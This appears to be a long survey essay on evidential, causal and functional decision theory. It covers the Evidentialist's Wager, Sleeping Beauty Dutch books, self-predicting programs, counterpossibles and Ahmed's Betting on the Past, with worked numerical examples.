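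An agent's reasons for cooperating also affect what her choice tells her about others. Exact copies make the same choice whatever their reason, even a whim. But if she cooperates because of an argument about correlated choices, that is evidence about people who would be moved by the same argument, and perhaps not about people who cooperate out of kindness. She has to choose a reference class, as the agent in Newcomb's problem does.

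### The Evidentialist's Wager

If the connection between two players' choices is too weak to matter, a connection of the same strength may still matter when there are enough players and the agent cares about what all of them achieve. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue on this basis in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist should usually follow EDT even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct.

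Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine instead of money. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Under EDT, taking only Box B saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both boxes saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only Box B.

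Suppose the agent gives EDT only a 1% chance of being right, and weighs each theory's difference by her credence in the theory. One-boxing gets 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and two-boxing gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she should take both boxes. But the universe is probably very large, and other agents may face similar problems. If her one-boxing makes it one percentage point more likely that another agent will one-box, that agent adds 0.088 lives to EDT's unweighted difference, but nothing to CDT's, because she has no causal effect on him. With 1,025 such agents, EDT's difference reaches 99 lives and the weighted differences are equal, so with any more she should one-box. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a modest requirement, citing an estimate that the Earth could sustain 10<sup>16</sup> future lives.

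The wager assumes that it makes sense to hedge between decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues support this with two cases. In the first, an opaque box may hold a million doses of the cure and the transparent box holds only a stick of gum. Most people would leave the gum. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds either nothing or a million doses and some gum. For EDT only the gum is at stake, but for CDT a million lives are, so it seems right to take both boxes. Someone who simply followed the theory she found more plausible would make the same choice in both cases.

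They admit that an agent who is unsure which decision theory is right should also be unsure how to hedge between them, which could lead to a regress. An infinite universe is another problem, because it might contain infinitely many doses whatever the agent does. They suggest comparing the expected results in larger and larger regions around the agent, but this method conflicts with the plausible principle that a world is better if it is better for some people and worse for nobody.

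Even if hedging is right, the wager relies on numbers that no record supports. The agent has never observed the strangers whose choices are supposed to be connected with hers. She also needs to know whether the connection helps or hurts her.

### Good Twins and Evil Twins

An agent's Good Twin tends to choose as she does and wants the same things. An Evil Twin's choices work against hers. Some Evil Twins choose as she does but have opposite values, and others share her values but tend to choose the opposite. MacAskill and colleagues describe an Evil Twin of the first kind, who gives his winnings to an "anti-charity" that undoes the work of a charity. If he plays for half her stakes and his choice always matches hers, then under EDT her decision has half the stakes it would have without him.

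Suppose there are *N* other agents, with a share *g* of Good Twins and a share *e* of Evil Twins. The rest have no connection with her. Her one-boxing raises by *k* the probability that a Good Twin will one-box, which is worth 8.8 lives to her if he does. It makes it more likely by the same amount that an Evil Twin will do something that is worse by 8.8 from her point of view. For EDT, the total advantage of one-boxing is then

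$$8.8\,[1 + Nk(g-e)]$$

Only the difference between the shares matters. With 100,000 other agents and a *k* of 0.01, the results are:

| Good Twins | Evil Twins | EDT's advantage for one-boxing, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 184.8 |
| 51% | 49% | 184.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 8.8 |
| 49% | 51% | −167.2 |

For an agent with 1% credence in EDT, the wager succeeds only if the advantage is more than 99, so Good Twins must outnumber Evil Twins by just over one percentage point. In the last row, EDT itself recommends taking both boxes.

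MacAskill and colleagues reply that it would be a striking coincidence if the two kinds were exactly balanced. If they aren't, the imbalance makes a large difference to EDT's expected values in one direction or the other. This is true of the actual shares, but EDT uses the agent's probabilities. Suppose she is certain that one kind has a majority of 51% to 49%, but has no idea which. The expected advantage is the average of 184.8 and −167.2, which is 8.8, so the strangers make no difference to her decision even though she knows that the shares are unequal.

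It would also be strange for her probabilities to balance exactly, and in a large enough population even the slightest imbalance determines EDT's advice. If she is 51% confident that the Good Twins are in the majority, the expected difference between the shares is 0.0004. This adds only 3.5 lives to EDT's advantage with 100,000 agents, but about 35,000 with a billion. The advice then depends on whether her confidence is slightly above or below 50%, although nothing she has observed could justify such a fine distinction. This is worse than in Newcomb's problem, because adding agents lowers the threshold without limit.

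She could look for evidence about which kind is more common. But agents who reason like her and have opposite values would do the same, and if she learned that her kind is in the majority, they would learn that theirs is in the minority. Because they had learned different things, they and she might no longer choose alike, and her choice could then be evidence only about her Good Twins.

Most strangers' values are presumably neither the same as hers nor the exact opposite. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies agents who reason alike but want different things and live in parts of the universe that can't affect each other. If an agent does something that benefits the others' values as well as her own, this is evidence that they will do the same for her, so all of them may gain. He shows that they must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities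 to gain the most from cooperating. Many strangers would then be useful partners, though not an agent with exactly opposite values, since whatever one of them gains the other loses. Cooperating this way also requires her to guess what distant minds want and which compromise they would choose.

### Whether one's own existence favours Good Twins

MacAskill and colleagues believe that correlated agents are much more common than anti-correlated ones. They call this a standard inductive inference, unless the agent has some reason to think she is special. She knows that one agent, herself, has her values and decides as she does, and this may seem to be evidence that there are more like her.

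To test the argument, suppose that every agent is either red or blue, that all of them reason alike, and that the two colours have opposite values. Either 60% of agents are red or 60% are blue, with equal prior probability. An agent discovers that she is red. If she may treat herself as picked at random from the whole population, the probability that reds are in the majority rises to 0.6. The expected share of Good Twins is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the expected share of Evil Twins is 0.48. This difference of 0.04 is larger than the difference the wager required with 100,000 agents.

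But if all she has learned is that at least one red agent exists, she has learned almost nothing, because a large population would contain some reds in either case. The existence argument therefore requires the stronger assumption that she is like a random pick. She must also avoid using the same fact twice. Her being red makes worlds with many reds more probable, and if she follows EDT, she then counts those reds again as agents who will choose as she does. Philosophers have studied this double counting in a puzzle about someone who may be repeating her own choices.

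### Counting the same choice twice

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. Halfers say that her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake. Thirders say it should be 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

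*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), on beliefs about who or when one is, gives an example in which a thirder who follows EDT goes wrong. Each time Beauty wakes, she chooses between Left, which pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and Right, which pays 2 if it landed tails. Before the experiment, a plan to choose Left is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and a plan to choose Right is worth 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2. But when the thirder wakes, she values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3. She values Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, because she expects to make the same choice on both days if the coin landed tails. She chooses Right because the second awakening has both raised her credence in tails and doubled her winnings.

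The red agent's reasoning has the same form. Before anyone knows their colour, the two possible majorities are equally likely, so the expected benefit of everyone one-boxing is zero by red standards. It becomes positive only when each red agent treats her own colour as evidence about the majority and then counts her twins. An evidentialist can avoid this by not updating on her colour, but she can then no longer argue that Good Twins are more common.

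### Conitzer's Dutch book

A halfer who follows EDT counts the second awakening only once. Rachael Briggs proved that such a halfer is safe from Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, points out that Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty always wakes with the same information, and describes a variant in which she doesn't.

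The experimenters now wake Beauty on both days. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour. If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 for certain:

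| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

She accepts Sunday's bet under either theory, since its expected payout is 21. Now suppose she wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with grey to follow, Monday with black to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Conitzer thinks that halfers and thirders will both consider these equally likely, so the probability that the second coin came up "opposite" is 2/3. Under CDT she declines the new bet, because its expected payout is 22 and it costs 24. Under EDT she reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she accepts in a black one too, which gives an expected gain of

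$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 18 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 24 = 4$$

So she accepts, and by the same reasoning she would accept in a black room.

According to Conitzer, she goes wrong because the black rooms she considers are a biased selection. Accepting in a black room loses money only if Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey. Now that she has seen a white room, she knows this didn't happen, so she counts the black-room bets only where they win. On Sunday she could have worked out that accepting the later bets whenever he offered them would lose her 3 on average.

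The argument assumes that an act is evidence of what one would do with different but symmetric information. If accepting in the white room were no evidence of what she would do in black ones, the bet would be worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 to her and she would decline. But the evidence doesn't have to be conclusive. Let *d* be the difference that accepting in the white room makes to the probability that she accepts in a black one. The bet is then worth 6*d* − 2, so EDT recommends it whenever *d* is above 1/3, the same threshold as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

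An evidentialist could reject the premise. Conitzer replies that if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, it would be absurd not to expect her to be kind to people on her right too. He allows that the colour of a room could matter to some people. But he needs only one case in which it doesn't, and he can stipulate that a brain examination has shown Beauty that colour doesn't influence her decisions.

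*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) uses a version of EDT that excludes the premise by definition. When an agent considers changing her choice, she assumes that she would make the same change wherever her information is exactly the same, and that her other choices would stay as they are. This blocks Conitzer's argument, but an evidentialist who adopted it for every decision could rarely treat her choice as evidence about the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because two players rarely have exactly the same information. The distant strangers in the wager almost never do. If she may not infer from her choice in a white room what she would choose in a black one, it is hard to see why she may infer from her own choice what somebody else would choose.

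Conitzer also gives a version without memory loss. One woman wakes whenever the original Beauty would have woken in a white room, and another whenever she would have woken in a black one. They think alike and share a bank account. If both follow EDT, they accept the same bets and lose 2 in total. Conitzer is less sure that this shows irrationality, because rational players can also do badly together in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike those players, however, the two women share a goal, which is to have as much as possible in their account.

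Beauty is right about what she would do in the other room, and she would still lose if her self-knowledge were perfect, so her loss doesn't support the complaint that she knows too little about herself. She could avoid the loss by keeping to the plan that looked best on Sunday, as cohesive decision theory requires, but EDT requires her to use what she has learned since. Conitzer suggests that an evidentialist might instead restrict her theory to evidence about things like lesions and predictions, where his argument doesn't seem to apply, though he doubts that she could do this coherently. She would also have to give up EDT's case for cooperating with a twin.

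## A program that can predict itself: conditioning on an act it is certain not to do

A computer program can know more about itself than any of the agents discussed so far, because it can read its own code and may be able to prove what it will do. If conditional probability is defined as a ratio, EDT needs every available act to have a probability above zero, but a program that has proved it will not perform an act may assign that act a probability of zero.

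Suppose a program must choose between A, which is worth 5, and B, which is worth 10, and can prove from its code that it will choose A. It then assigns B a probability of 0, so P(S|B) is undefined for every state S. EDT therefore can't rank B above A, even though B has the higher payoff.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, treat this as a serious defect. They want a procedure that identifies an agent's best act from a full description of the agent and its world. In a deterministic world, an accurate enough description gives every act but one a probability of zero, so EDT cannot compare the agent's options.

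### An act that only a fault could cause

A proof about the program's code doesn't cover hardware failures. If a cosmic ray could flip a bit in memory and make the program do B, the probability of B is slightly above zero and the ratio has a value. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this does not help much. They imagine an agent that will take the best act only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the best act, then it has been damaged and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. EDT may therefore rank the best act below a worse one.

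Let the chance of a fault be one in a billion. A fault lowers the program's payoff by 100 and always makes it do B, which it never does otherwise. Given B, a fault is certain, so V(B) = 10 − 100 = −90, while V(A) = 5. The program chooses A every time and gets 5 less than it would by choosing B. CDT uses the same tiny probability of a fault for both acts, so it recommends B.

The program's prediction that it will choose A also supports itself, because being sure of A makes B look terrible, which is why the program chooses A. If faults instead made it do whichever act it would not have chosen, a program that was sure to choose B would value B at about 10 and A at −95, so it would keep choosing B. Each prediction gives the program a reason to fulfil it, whereas each prediction Tereza made about herself in Death in Damascus gave her a reason to do the opposite. The program can't use EDT to find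 out that fulfilling one prediction is worth twice as much as fulfilling the other.

Van Fraassen's prisoners had a similar problem with slips, and the evidentialist could answer that a prisoner chooses only what to try to do. On the same reasoning, the program would condition on its calculation favouring B, rather than on B happening. That would not be a sign of a fault, but the program can prove that its calculation favours A, so the calculation favouring B has probability zero. The program can either evaluate B as the result of a fault or not evaluate it at all.

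### How much doubt the program needs

The difficulty disappears if the program has even a small chance of doing B for some other reason. Let *r* be the probability that it does B without a fault. The probability of a fault given B is then about 10<sup>−9</sup>/(10<sup>−9</sup> + *r*):

| Probability of B without a fault | Probability of a fault given B | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −90 |
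| 1 in a billion | 0.5 | −40 |
| 19 in a billion | 0.05 | 5 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 9.9 |
| 40% | 0.0000000025 | 10 |

EDT recommends B whenever *r* is above 19 in a billion. The last row could describe a program that hasn't finished its calculation and assigns a 40% probability to B turning out better. Such uncertainty is normal. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a reasoner can know the laws of logic and a program's source code without knowing what the program will output.

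EDT goes wrong in the example only if the program is almost perfectly certain what it will do before it has compared the acts. How certain it must be depends on numbers such as the fault rate. If faults happened once in a thousand choices instead of once in a billion, the program would need to give a probability of about 1.9% to doing B for reasons other than a fault to avoid the error, and an agent with firm habits might give it less.

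This doubt also doesn't help Soares and Fallenstein much, because they want to define the best act from a complete description of the agent, which would leave no doubt about what the agent will do.

### Acting at random

A programmer can create this doubt by making the program occasionally choose at random, as Demski's robots did. If the program does B at random once in a million choices, EDT values B at 9.9, and the program starts to choose it. Programs that learn by trial and reward often explore this way, because they can't learn an act's value without sometimes doing it.

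Random acts also provide better evidence than most. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that when an agent learns from its own experience, no hidden common cause influences both its exploratory acts and its rewards. Visits to the doctor are correlated with illness, but an agent that visited at random could learn what effect the visits have. The argument doesn't extend to an agent that learns from other people's experience, because their reasons for acting may also have affected how they fared. This is the charge about typicality again, and an agent that explores at random avoids it by relying on its own record instead of other people's.

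But exploration also removes much of EDT's distinctive advice. Suppose a program faces Newcomb's problem against a predictor that has read its code but can't foresee the outcome of its random device. If the program normally takes one box, it knows that the million is there. On the rare occasions when it takes both, it gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so EDT recommends taking both. Once it normally takes both, the opaque box is empty, and taking only that box at random would get it nothing instead of $1,000. It therefore keeps taking both, as a CDT program would. Two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma end up defecting for the same reason if their random devices are independent. If the predictor could foresee the random device's outcome, or if the two copies shared one device, the correlation would remain and EDT would still recommend one-boxing or cooperating.

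Soares and Fallenstein consider it unsatisfactory to add uncertainty about the agent's act, and the example suggests why. The program needs to estimate what would happen if it chose one box, but its experiments show what happens when a random device chooses one box for it. These are different questions if somebody has predicted the program's choice. Exploration can also be dangerous, since some acts are too harmful to try even once.

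### Blackmail by someone who has read the code

The difference between choosing an act and doing it by accident also affects Evidential Blackmail, a case that Soares and Fallenstein use against the metatickle defence. A program that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal at a company it has invested in. The scandal would cost the program $150 million. An honest researcher who has read the program's code finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the program would pay her $100 million if she asked. She asks for the money only if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and the program would refuse. Her message explains all this.

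When the program gets the message, paying is a sign that there is no scandal and refusing is a sign that there is one. Under EDT it therefore pays and loses $100 million rather than refuse and lose $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. Programs that would pay get the message whenever there is no scandal, and lose $100.2 million on average. Programs that would refuse get it only when there is a scandal, and lose $0.6 million on average, which is the expected cost of the scandal itself.

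According to Soares and Fallenstein, Eells's appeal to self-knowledge doesn't work here. That seems right if the researcher's prediction can never be wrong. But suppose she predicts only what the code will do, and an unforeseeable fault very occasionally makes the program do the opposite. If the program knows that its code will have it pay, the message means that there is no scandal. Refusing by accident would then cost it nothing, so EDT recommends refusing, which contradicts the prediction that it will pay. If the program knows that its code will have it refuse, the message means that there is a scandal. It would then lose 150 million by refusing and 250 million by accidentally paying, so EDT again recommends refusing. The near-certainty that made the program undervalue B therefore protects it from blackmail.

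### Conditional probability without the ratio

A theorist can avoid the division by zero by treating conditional probability as basic rather than defining it as a ratio. There are independent reasons to do so. For example, if someone picks a point at random between 0 and 1, the probability that it is exactly 0.5 is zero, but given that it is 0.5, it is certainly less than 0.6.

P(fault|B) can then have a value even if P(B) is zero, but the rules of probability don't determine that value. They require that P(fault and B) equal P(fault|B) times P(B), and when P(B) is zero, both sides are zero whatever P(fault|B) is. A program that sets P(fault|B) to 0 values B at 10 and chooses B, which contradicts its proof that it will choose A. A program that sets P(fault|B) to 1 values B at −90 and chooses A. Setting it to 1 is also the natural choice, because a fault is the obvious explanation if a program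 does something its code rules out.

So this remedy supplies the missing value but does not solve the cosmic ray problem, which Soares and Fallenstein consider the main one. Conditioning on an act also means taking into account whatever could in fact have caused the agent to do it, and they think those causes are irrelevant to what would happen if the agent chose it.

### Whether a certain agent still has a choice

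An evidentialist could reply that a program certain to choose A has no decision left to make. Levi similarly held that an act is not an option for a person who is certain not to do it. This reply works if the program became certain only by comparing the two acts and preferring A, because it then had a value for B while it was deciding, which is when it needed one.

The reply that the program has no choice is less convincing when the program is certain of its act before it chooses. The program in the example could have gained 5 by choosing B, and telling it that it has no choice doesn't make A any better. The reply would also excuse a program that predicted all its mistakes, though its designer still needs to be able to say that it chose badly.

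It isn't clear, though, that everything with a fixed output makes a choice. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a program that always outputs "Low", and ask whether a rock with the word written on it would count as an agent too. They use the program to show a problem with another method, which ranks outcomes from best to worst and searches for a proof that some act leads to the best outcome, then the next best, and so on. It recommends the first act for which it finds a proof. But anything follows from a false statement. Once the method has proved that the program won't output "Medium", it can also prove that if the program outputs "Medium", it gets the best outcome, even though "High" would actually be best.

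The method works better when a program uses it to make its own decision. If the program could prove that it would not choose B, it could also prove that B led to the best outcome, so it would choose B, contradicting the first proof. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the result that no such proof exists, provided the program's system of arithmetic is consistent. The program therefore never rules out an act before choosing. This resembles the weak thesis about deliberation, that an agent never gives any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, but here it follows from how the program decides.

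The method needs a proof of what each act will lead to, and in a world with chance events there may be no such proof. Soares and Fallenstein think a version with expected utilities would have to condition on the program's output, and the problem of probability zero would return.

### Supposing that the calculation came out differently

A robot planning a delivery usually leaves itself out of the calculation. In *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a robot on a space station launches a pizza on an hour-long route. The customer's simulation shows that another route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot objects that this simulation covers only the pizza's flight, and that a complete one would include the robot and its programming, so it could never show the robot using the other route. The judge accepts the customer's simulation. Other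 robots have tried running complete simulations, but each saw only itself starting a simulation, which contained another, and so on until the computer ran out of memory.

The customer's simulation works because it treats the launch as something the planner can set freely. In the version of CDT that Vassend prefers, an agent treats her act the same way, cutting it off from its causes, so she can evaluate an act she is certain not to do. The drawback is that a program facing its own copy considers outcomes in which the two choose differently.

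Functional decision theory (FDT), the alternative that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose, varies the result of the calculation instead of the act. Let F be the output of the agent's decision procedure, and let do(F = A) mean that we set this output to A and work out what changes as a result. FDT gives an act the value

$$V_F(A) = \sum_S P(S \mid \mathrm{do}(F = A))\, u(A,S)$$

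Under FDT, the program in the cosmic-ray example should choose B, because a different result of its calculation would not make a fault more likely. A program facing its copy should cooperate, since the same calculation produces both choices. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) calls this kind of connection subjunctive dependence. If Death's predictions depend on Tereza's decision procedure in this way, she should stay in Damascus, as EDT also recommends.

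FDT's advice can depend on which calculation we imagine coming out differently. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who differ only in their serial numbers. If at least one agent pays $1 to volunteer, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1 million. One version of FDT chooses the agent's output only for the serial number it has seen. loops believes that this version treats the other agents' decisions as independent, so nobody volunteers and nobody gets anything. Another version chooses a plan that covers every serial number. It can select a plan in which only agent 1 volunteers, which is worth about $999,000 to an agent who hasn't yet seen its number.

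### Whether there is an answer about the other calculation

A deterministic program's output is a mathematical fact. If the program outputs A, then evaluating do(F = B) requires working out what would have happened if a mathematical truth had been false. Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible a counterpossible. Kocurek observes in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* that FDT needs a theory of counterpossibles.

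Two pocket calculators both give 12 for 7 + 5. If one were broken and gave 13, the other would still give 12. FDT requires a different supposition, that 7 + 5 is itself 13 and both calculators show it. But then we also need to know what 7 + 6 is, and arithmetic has no rule for how far the change should spread. Soares and Fallenstein had already asked which laws of logic such a supposition would break, and how this would affect other programs. The effect on an exact copy might be clear enough, but they also mention a program written in another language, and an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite.

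Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has shown how to discover these connections from observation and experiment. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory", but elsewhere they describe the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that it is philosophical too. In her view, there are no facts to discover about what would be true if a program had halted when it doesn't, or had returned an output that it doesn't return. FDT needs these counterfactuals, so she concludes that it is ill-defined and that no further technical work can make it precise.

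Her objection is more serious than the complaint that FDT is hard to apply. A researcher can test a claim about causes by intervening, for example by making a machine do B and watching what follows. But making a deterministic program return B requires changing the program or its input, so the test doesn't reveal what the original would have brought about by returning B. People agree about what would follow in some cases, such as exact copies, but a defender of FDT would still have to explain what makes the agreed answers correct and how to extend them to programs that are merely similar.

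EDT doesn't need these counterfactuals as long as the program is uncertain what it will output. A program that hasn't finished calculating can give B a probability of 40% and estimate what else is likely to be true if its calculation favours B. The calculation could still favour B given what the program has worked out so far, even if a cleverer program could already prove that it won't. jessicata exempts this approach, which she calls logical EDT, from her objection. It gives the right answer in the cosmic-ray example and lets copies cooperate, but it no longer applies once the program has worked out what it will do.

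## A bet on the past: whether one may treat one's own act as evidence of nothing earlier

If a deliberating agent had to regard her act as evidence of nothing earlier, EDT would no longer give most of its controversial advice. She could not treat smoking as evidence of a lesion, or taking one box as evidence of yesterday's prediction. Price, in *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, finds this view in a 1929 manuscript by Frank Ramsey. This view goes further than Joyce's Evidential Autonomy Thesis, which lets an agent ignore evidence about what she will choose but not evidence about what her choice indicates.

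### A sign to everyone but the agent

Price starts from Bertrand Russell's claim that nothing in fundamental physics explains why causes come before effects. This leaves the puzzle of why nobody should act for the sake of something earlier. Suppose a lottery took place yesterday and you haven't heard the result. You would like to have won, but it seems pointless to do anything today for the sake of having won. Saying that effects come after causes by definition doesn't solve the puzzle.

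Ramsey thought that while you are choosing, none of your possible acts makes any past event more or less probable for you. He wrote that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". Other people can still treat your act as a sign of what happened before it, and so can you when you look back on it. On his account, when we say that we can't affect the past, we are describing this feature of a chooser's degrees of belief, and the difference between cause and effect comes from the situation of someone who is deciding.

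Price reads Ramsey as generalising the familiar idea that knowing what you will do conflicts with being free to choose it. If nothing in the past is evidence, from the agent's point of view, about which act she will choose, then her act is not evidence about the past either, because probabilistic independence is symmetric.

In Newcomb's problem, let *m* be the agent's probability that the million is in the opaque box. On Ramsey's view, this probability stays the same whichever act she considers. EDT then values one-boxing at 1,000,000*m* dollars and two-boxing at 1,000,000*m* + 1,000 dollars, so it recommends taking both boxes. It reaches CDT's answer without mentioning causes, which appeals to anyone who, like Ramsey and Price, wants to explain causation in terms of deliberation.

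But the agent also needs a reason to hold these beliefs. If 99% of earlier one-boxers found the million, she accepts that each of their choices was a good sign of what the box contained. They deliberated too, and their choices were as much up to them as hers is to her. On Ramsey's view, she should make an exception for the act she is now choosing, and drop the exception as soon as she has acted.

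### Crystal balls and chocolate

In an earlier paper, *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), Price takes a different line on Newcomb's problem. He begins with a tension in Lewis's work. Lewis held that an agent's credences should normally match the chances she knows about, but he allowed an exception for someone who believes she has direct access to the outcome of a chance process, for example through a crystal ball. Price argues that this exception sometimes amounts to recommending EDT.

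Suppose you can bet on a fair coin, winning $100 if it lands heads and losing $110 if it lands tails. A seer who is right 99% of the time tells you that it will land heads if you bet and tails if you don't. You are sure that betting has no effect on the coin. If you go by the coin's 50% chance of heads, the bet's expected value is −$5. But if you trust the seer over the coin's 50% chance, your probability of heads given that you bet is 0.99, and the expected value is $97.90. If you accept the second figure, you are using your own act as evidence about something you don't think you can influence.

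Price's remedy is to redefine causation so that beliefs about causes, by definition, constrain the conditional probabilities EDT uses. EDT and causal decision theory then can't disagree. On this account, a trustworthy crystal ball involves strange causation rather than a divergence between evidence and causation. Price recommends one-boxing in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem and agrees with causalists about the realistic ones.

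This conflicts with Ramsey's claim that an agent's act can never be a sign of the past for her. Price says he has a criterion for telling problems with an ordinary predictor from problems with a supernatural one. He needs one because an ordinary predictor's record can be just as long and accurate. Causalists can also object that calling the connection causal doesn't change the decision, since the million is already either in the box or not.

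*Egan and Agents* discusses another of Price's examples, in which Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Eating chocolate doesn't cause migraines, but people often crave it when they are already in the state that leads to one. Coco should obviously eat the chocolate. Price doubts that Coco can have the conditional probabilities that would make EDT forbid eating it. *Egan and Agents* assumes that Coco can have them, and attributes the mistake to how EDT uses them.

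Suppose Coco's probability of being in the pre-migraine state is 0.9 if he eats and 0.2 if he abstains. If he is in that state, the 0.2 is misleading, and if he isn't, the 0.9 is. Ordinary evidence can also mislead, since a sore throat sometimes comes without a cold. But Coco either has a sore throat or doesn't, and whichever is true usually indicates correctly whether he has a cold. When he compares two acts, he relies on both probabilities at once, so one of them is certain to mislead him. The proposed solution is again to calculate as if the two probabilities were equal, and it is meant to work even for someone who accepts Price's main premises.

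An evidentialist can answer that Coco never has to believe both figures. His 0.2 describes how things probably are if he abstains, and it can be correct even if he eats. The objection assumes that he should judge each act against the state he is actually in, which is the causalist's standard. That standard is easier to assess in a case where the link between act and past is certain.

### Betting on the Past

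Ahmed devised such a case, and *Causal Decision Theory is false* sets it out in detail. Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
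| Bet 1 (she raises her hand) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 (she lowers her hand) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie believes that she is free to take either bet and that the distant past and the laws determine which one she takes. So she is certain that P is true if she lowers her hand and false if she raises it. The $10 win and the $10 loss can't happen. EDT values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1, and recommends Bet 2.

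CDT asks what would happen if she took each bet. According to Lewis's account of such conditionals, if she did something other than what she actually does, the past would have been the same until shortly beforehand. Then a "small miracle", such as the firing of one extra neuron, would have broken the actual laws and moved her hand. P is about a time long before any such miracle, so it would have been true or false just the same. If *p* is her probability for P, then

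$$U(\text{Bet 1}) = 10p - (1-p) = 11p - 1$$

$$U(\text{Bet 2}) = p - 10(1-p) = 11p - 10$$

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever *p* is, so CDT recommends a bet that Suzie is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

EDT can recommend Bet 2 even if she isn't certain of determinism. If nothing in the past determines her act, P is false, and Bet 2 loses $10. Let *g* be her probability that the past determines her act, and suppose it is the same whichever bet she takes. Bet 2 is then worth 11*g* − 10 and Bet 1 is worth −1, so EDT recommends Bet 2 if *g* is above 9/11, or about 82%.

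A causalist might object that someone whose act was settled 10 million years ago has no choice to make. *Causal Decision Theory is false* answers this objection by using "free" in a modest sense, on which Suzie is free only if CDT should apply to her decision. If CDT doesn't apply to her, it doesn't apply to anyone who believes in determinism, including a determinist facing Newcomb's boxes. Schwarz, who usually defends CDT, calls the chapter of Ahmed's book that contains the case a "powerful challenge" in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*.

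### Who is claiming an exemption

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who expects to beat the predictor's record can say that she may be unlike the earlier players. Suzie can't say this about Bet 1, because her case doesn't depend on statistics about people who resemble her. She believes that the past and the laws settle every movement anyone makes, including her own. If determinism is true, nobody with a choice like hers can win Bet 1 or lose Bet 2. If she thought that raising her hand left P as likely as before, she would be treating herself as the one person whose movements the laws don't cover.

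This is a serious problem for Ramsey's view, because Suzie contradicts herself if she follows it while undecided. Let *b* be her probability of taking Bet 2. Since P is true exactly when she takes Bet 2, her probability for P is also *b*, but her probability for P given that she takes Bet 2 is 1. The view requires these to be equal, which they are only if she is already certain that she will take Bet 2. She might follow Levi and Spohn and assign no probability to her act or to P, but she would still know that P must be true if she takes Bet 2. To keep Ramsey's view, she has to set aside her belief in determinism while she deliberates, and nothing she has learned gives her a reason to do that.

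An ordinary causalist is less open to this objection. Like the causalist who faces her own copy, she can expect to lose, and she claims only that she would have lost $10 by taking Bet 2. But she also knows that everyone who takes Bet 2 wins a dollar, and she would expect a stranger who took it to win. Her claim about what would have happened to her depends on a miracle that she is certain never occurs, so any exemption from the laws that she makes is for herself as she would have been had she chosen differently.

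An evidentialist can describe the choice without a miracle. As far as Suzie knows, there are two possible histories, one in which P has always been true and she lowers her hand, and one in which P has always been false and she raises it. She can't change either, but she doesn't know which is hers, and she would rather it were the first. A causalist will call this managing the news. The usual complaint about managing the news is that the agent gives up something she could have had, as the student in the exam case gives up a free evening. Suzie supposedly gives up $9 by taking Bet 2, but she doesn't win that $9 in any history consistent with her beliefs.

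### The addict's record

In the last chapter of his book, Ahmed examines the independence view, which he calls the Ramsey Thesis. According to Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT? (EDC, ch.8)*, Ahmed finds none of the arguments for it convincing. The best of them is that, for someone deliberating, the question of what she will do is the same as what she should do. For example, a gambling addict may have often given in before. Her record is no reason to give in tonight, so it doesn't bear on what she should do. If the two questions are the same, it doesn't bear on what she will do either.

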